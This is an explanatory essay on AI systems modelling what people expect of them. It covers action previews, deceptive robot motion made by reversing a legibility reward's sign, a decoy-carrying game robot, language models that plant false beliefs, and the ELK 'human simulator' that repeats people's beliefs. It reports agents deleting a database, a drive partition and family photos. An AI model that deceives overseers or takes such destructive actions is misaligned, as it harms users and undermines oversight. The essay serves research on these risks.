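Previews slow an agent down, and it may be unable to preview steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues add that agents can skip approval steps and that people can start approving everything without looking. An agent could use second-order prediction to ask less often. Suppose 10 of its 200 actions would surprise the user. If it recognises 8 of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190, she sees 27 previews instead of 200, but 2 surprising actions go ahead without one. Since one of those 2 could delete a database, it seems safer for the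 agent to ask before every irreversible action and to rely on its predictions only for the rest.

### Should an AI do only what its overseers would predict?

One argument in AI alignment is that this caution should apply to everything an AI does. The AI would then act only in ways its overseers would predict, and would stop and report whenever its plan fell outside their expectations.

With such a rule, people would learn about surprising plans before the AI carried them out. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. If the agent had reported its plan beforehand, people would have had time to find out whether it had misunderstood them or they had misunderstood it.

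Oversight also depends on accurate expectations, because people decide what to inspect and which permissions to grant based on what they think an AI will do. Someone who expects an agent to edit one file has no reason to watch the database. If the agent does only what she expects, she is more likely to be checking the right things.

Both benefits require a good estimate of h. An AI using the egocentric baseline would never find a mismatch, so the rule would never stop it.

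People's predictions are also coarse, as Parekh and colleagues assumed for robot movements, and nobody could predict every line that a coding agent writes. Everyday categories don't always separate safe actions from dangerous ones, though coarse predictions may be enough when they do, as when the students treated sending an email differently from getting advice. Someone who asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop presumably expected it to move or remove some files, and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. A useful prediction would have to cover what the agent deletes and whether anyone can restore it.

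A stricter version of the rule would also block useful work. People often turn to an AI because they can't find the answer themselves, and a diagnosis that no doctor had considered is valuable partly because nobody expected it. The reply is that an AI can have unexpected ideas without taking unexpected actions. It can present the diagnosis, and the treatment is no longer a surprise once the doctors have checked the diagnosis and agreed to treat it. This seems right when people have time to check the answer and are able to judge it. If they can't judge it, their approval makes the action expected but not much safer.

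Harmful behaviour can be predictable. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business repeatedly persuaded the Claude agent running it to cut prices and give goods away, until the business went broke. By the end, regular customers could probably have predicted that it would give in. Overseers who foresee harm can forbid it in advance, but here the customers were best placed to predict the behaviour, and they benefited from it. The rule therefore needs to be combined with limits on what the AI may do.

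In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safety depends mainly on AI systems refusing opportunities to go rogue, such as chances to seek power over people, and that their motives don't have to resemble ours for this to work. He compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. He accepts that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals in systems smarter than people. Even on his view, overseers need to be able to reliably predict whether an AI will refuse.

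It is also hard to say at what level of description an action has to be predictable. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition. A user who saw "clear the cache" in a preview would probably have approved it, and one who saw the command itself might not have understood it. Previews could instead describe effects, such as how many files will be deleted, and the agent could try the command on a copy first. But a description of effects is only as accurate as the agent's forecast, and this agent may have expected to clear only the cache. A permission limited to the project's folder doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. It is also firmer than a prohibition in a prompt, which an agent weighs against its other instructions, as Wang and colleagues point out.

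A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The AI could use any method within fixed permissions, but it would take actions that are irreversible or affect other people only if its overseers expected those effects and had agreed to them. It would then need to predict their answers to only a few coarse questions, such as whether they expect it to delete anything. That is closer to what second-order prediction has achieved so far. For example, Brooks and Szafir's program could tell mainly whether people thought a robot might hit them.

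## How the same calculation can serve deception

A robot that has an estimate of what the nurse expects can warn her that its plan is different, or it can choose a plan that keeps her from finding out. Both uses need the same estimate. In planners that calculate what an observer will infer, the formulas for the two uses can differ by only a minus sign.

### Reversing the sign of the reward

Suppose the robot is heading for A and an observer is unsure whether its goal is A or B. A legibility reward rises as she becomes more confident that the goal is A. If a programmer reverses the reward's sign, the robot scores best when she is confident that the goal is B. The observer model doesn't change, so a left step is still evidence for A and a right step is equally strong evidence for B.

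| First two steps | Simulated belief in A | Legibility reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0.94 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| One left, one right | 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both right | 0.06 | −1.33 | 1.33 |

The robot still has to reach A eventually, so misleading the observer makes its route longer. An inaccurate observer model is also as much of a problem for a deceptive robot as for an honest one. After two steps to the right, the person in the original example who treated each step as weaker evidence would still give A a probability of 0.31, while the robot would predict that it had fooled her almost completely.

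In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) kept the observer model from the earlier work on legibility, but their program looked for the movement that minimized, rather than maximized, the average probability the model assigned to the robot's true goal.

The researchers had first asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot. The six people exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal in 67% of cases, switched between the two goals in 14%, and kept the robot's goal ambiguous for as long as possible in about 5%. The program could produce all three strategies from the same observer model by using a different reward for each. For example, it produced the ambiguous path by minimising the difference between the probabilities of the two goals.

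Chakraborti and colleagues' taxonomy treats hiding a goal as the inverse of legibility and hiding a plan as the inverse of predictability. It also separates hiding the truth from showing something false. A robot that takes one step in each direction hides its goal, while a robot that takes two steps to the right suggests a false one. Hiding a goal can be innocent. For example, a hospital robot might reasonably keep visitors from working out which patient is getting a particular medicine.

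When Dragan and colleagues tested the movements on people, the program's path was about as deceptive as the animator's. But the strategy that worked best for a single deception stopped working when the robot had to deceive people repeatedly. Real people learn that the robot misleads them, which the simulation of the observer leaves out. Deception could also damage trust, especially when people thought it was intentional. Some people explained it away because they didn't believe a robot would deceive anyone on purpose.

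Honest signals should become more useful with repetition. If the robot always moves to one side of the hall before turning into the corridor, the nurse will learn what that means. Repeated contact therefore seems to favour honest uses of the calculation, but it gives people little protection in a single encounter or when they never discover that the robot misled them.

### A robot that planned around its opponent's beliefs

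*Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action* (Gray and Breazeal, 2014) describes an early case in which a robot plays a simple game against a person. Each player carries either a football or a cylinder to a goal area. The robot goes first, and the person wins by bringing the same object as the robot. Screens hide the goal areas, but the players can see each other on the way.

The robot planned by running a copy of its own control program, disconnected from its sensors and motors, through possible sequences of actions faster than real time. The copy tracked what the person could see at each moment and what she would conclude. The robot searched until it found a sequence that produced the beliefs its programmers had specified. These could include beliefs about what the robot knew, since the simulated person had her own model of the robot. Gray and Breazeal limited this recursion to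 two levels.

In a test of three settings, 113 people watched a video of the robot's turn and said which object they would play. The robot played the cylinder in all three settings.

| What the robot aimed for | Chose the football | Chose the cylinder | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the football and hide the cylinder | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| Hide the cylinder | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| No aim concerning beliefs | 3 | 31 | 1 |

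The robot fooled 31 of the 41 people who saw it carry the decoy. After a second video showed them the hidden cylinder, 18 of the 41 chose the cylinder, 15 had no preference and 8 stayed with the football. Three of the undecided suspected another trick. The number who would want this robot on their team rose from 10 to 26, so people who had just been shown the deception often took it as a sign of a useful partner.

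Gray and Breazeal point out that the same mechanism would also work for a cooperative robot, which could check, for instance, that its arm wasn't blocking a person's view of an object it was trying to show them. They chose a competitive game because it exercised the whole system in a simple setting.

### Language models that arrange what others see

Gray and Breazeal built an observer model into their robot. Developers don't write one into a language model, but Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues found in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) that some models can still plan around what others will believe. The models had to produce beliefs through actions rather than conversation, by moving characters and objects between rooms, putting objects in containers and changing objects' settings.

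In one example, the player has to get Olivia to end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The player can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Other goals were nested, such as making one character believe that another believes something. The researchers combined up to three such goals in a task, and the player had to achieve them all at once. They set 120 combinations in each of five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which gave 600 tasks. Of these, 440 involved at least one false belief.

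Six models attempted every task. Forty people recruited online each passed two practice tasks, then did 15 tasks using a click-and-drag display. The models also answered questions about ready-made stories in which the same goals had already been achieved. A model passed a story only if it answered every question about it correctly.

| False-belief tasks | Succeeded by acting | Answered all the questions |
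|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Three of the models were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at using that information to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, and in 74 tasks it acted successfully after failing the matching questions. A player has one advantage over a reader, because she can choose a simple sequence of events while a reader has to follow whatever happened in the story. GPT-5 is from 2025, so current models may well do better.

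All six models did better when they only had to produce true beliefs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of the odds on a true-belief task. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, but it seems a weak one. A player can give someone a true belief just by letting her watch, while giving her a false one also requires controlling what she misses. People showed the same gap, presumably because the false-belief tasks were harder for them too, not because they were reluctant to deceive fictional characters. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable of the six.

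The models had no reason to produce these beliefs except their instructions, so the study measured their ability to do it and not their inclination. The characters went wherever the player sent them and believed only what they had seen, whereas a real person in Olivia's place might refuse to leave the room or wonder why an AI was asking her to. The goals concerned where people and objects were or what state an object was in, never what a character expected the model to do.

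### Learning to say what a person would believe

In these experiments, someone gave the system the goal of misleading an observer, but a system might also learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how this could happen with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to follow the AI's plans, so they judge each plan by the AI's prediction of what a camera will show afterwards. A plan that protects the diamond will look good on camera, but so will one that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal. To predict the picture correctly, the AI has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. It would help a great deal if people could ask it whether the diamond is still there.

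Suppose the developers add a component, called a reporter, that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, hoping that it will also answer truthfully in cases where they can't tell. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A direct translator reads what the AI's calculations represent about the diamond and puts it into words.
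- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

If people label every simple case correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so training doesn't favour either. If people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. For example, if they mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples, a perfect direct translator matches 990 of the labels and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

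Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who arranged a scene knows more about it than an onlooker, so her labels would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that simulates an extremely thorough onlooker who considers every explanation a person could think of. If other AI systems help people understand more, a reporter could simulate people who have that help. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data alone won't solve the problem in the worst case.

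They reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, so their report doesn't predict that ordinary training will produce human simulators. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The distinction is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight of a model's answers during training, telling the model how good the oversight is, and then asking in deployment for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Depending on how the model extrapolates, it might give what it knows to be true, or only what a more careful person would believe.

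### When the question is about the AI

A human simulator does the same kind of open-loop calculation as the car that estimated what a driver expected. Unlike in second-order prediction, the human belief it estimates is about a diamond rather than the AI. Christiano and colleagues chose questions like the one about the diamond because they concern plain facts about the outside world, not what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

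A reporter that has learned to simulate what people believe may also do so when asked about its own conduct, in which case it simulates their beliefs about the AI. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a hypothetical example in which a person asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model calculates that a human would most likely believe it is, so it answers yes.

If the question is what the AI will do next, the simulated answer is ĥ. The last row of this table uses the earlier example of the nurse who hasn't heard that the corridor is open.

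| Question | Truth | What the person believes | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there? (The real one is in view.) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the diamond there? (A fake is in view.) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which way will you go to the ward? | Through the corridor | The long way round | Through the corridor | The long way round |

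The nurse would hear her own expectation repeated and take it as confirmation. A more accurate ĥ makes this worse, because with a poor estimate the AI's answer would sometimes contradict her expectation. Asking an AI about its plans can correct a person's expectations only if the answer comes from the AI's self-prediction.

Testers could look for this problem by separately measuring h, what the AI says about itself, and how it behaves. If its statements match people's expectations more closely than they match its behaviour, something is wrong. But this alone wouldn't show that the AI is deliberately telling people what they already believe. Blandfort and Pawar found that models know little about their own general tendencies, and a model that doesn't know how it behaves may fall back on common opinion about AI.

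### Whether AI systems should model people at all

If the same knowledge of people can be used to inform them or mislead them, one precaution is to build systems without that knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that safety researchers should put more work into this approach, though they don't claim it is always possible or best.

Their main reason is that people need an independent way to check an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and the design looks good to its reviewers. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about reviewers, the design probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of what reviewers approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker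 evidence of what she knows.

Suppose half of an AI's possible designs are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to reviewers. If 10% of the bad ones also look good, a design that passes review has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI uses a model of the reviewers to raise that 10% to 60%, the chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

Leaving out human models doesn't entirely remove this problem. If developers adjust the system after reviewers see through a misleading design and reject it, they still select for designs that reviewers can't see through. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it acts only when people review a result, not throughout the AI's own search.

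Their other main reason is that a programming error could reverse the sign of an AI's objective. An AI that solves puzzles would presumably become bad at puzzles, but one whose objective depends on a detailed model of what people want could do much more harm. The legible robot's change into a deceptive one is a small-scale example. They write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They also worry that an AI's model of a person might be detailed enough to have experiences of its own, which would matter morally.

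An AI needs some model of people to avoid surprising them, and Chakraborti and colleagues start their taxonomy from this point. A robot with no model of the nurse could stay within fixed permissions or announce everything it did, but it couldn't tell that the corridor was the one thing worth mentioning.

A robot without an observer model can also mislead people by accident. Its most efficient route to A may start out looking like a route to B, and the robot has no way to notice this. Dragan and colleagues note that a robot able to calculate how deceptive a movement is can use the result to avoid deceiving anyone unintentionally.

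The proposal also comes too late for many systems. Nobody gave GPT-5 a model of Olivia, yet it could usually lead her to believe something false. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in a computer-generated world, and developers train language models on human text. Oversight can also teach a system about people, because overseers who comment on an AI's reasoning as well as its results show it how they think.

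Their argument is still persuasive for systems whose work has little to do with people, such as proving theorems or predicting the shapes of proteins. These systems would work nearly as well without information about their users, and checking a system for any reasoning about people is probably easier than checking whether such reasoning is harmless. Even then, the separation may be incomplete because, as Kumar and Garrabrant admit, puzzles carry some information about the people who set them.

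A limited observer model may be a reasonable compromise for robots and assistants that work among people. A designer can limit it to a few coarse questions, such as whether a user expects the AI to delete files, and anyone who reads the program can check the sign of the reward. A language model lacks both safeguards, because its knowledge of people is already broad and its code doesn't specify how it will use that knowledge. Developers therefore have to test how it behaves when a person's false belief would help it finish a task.
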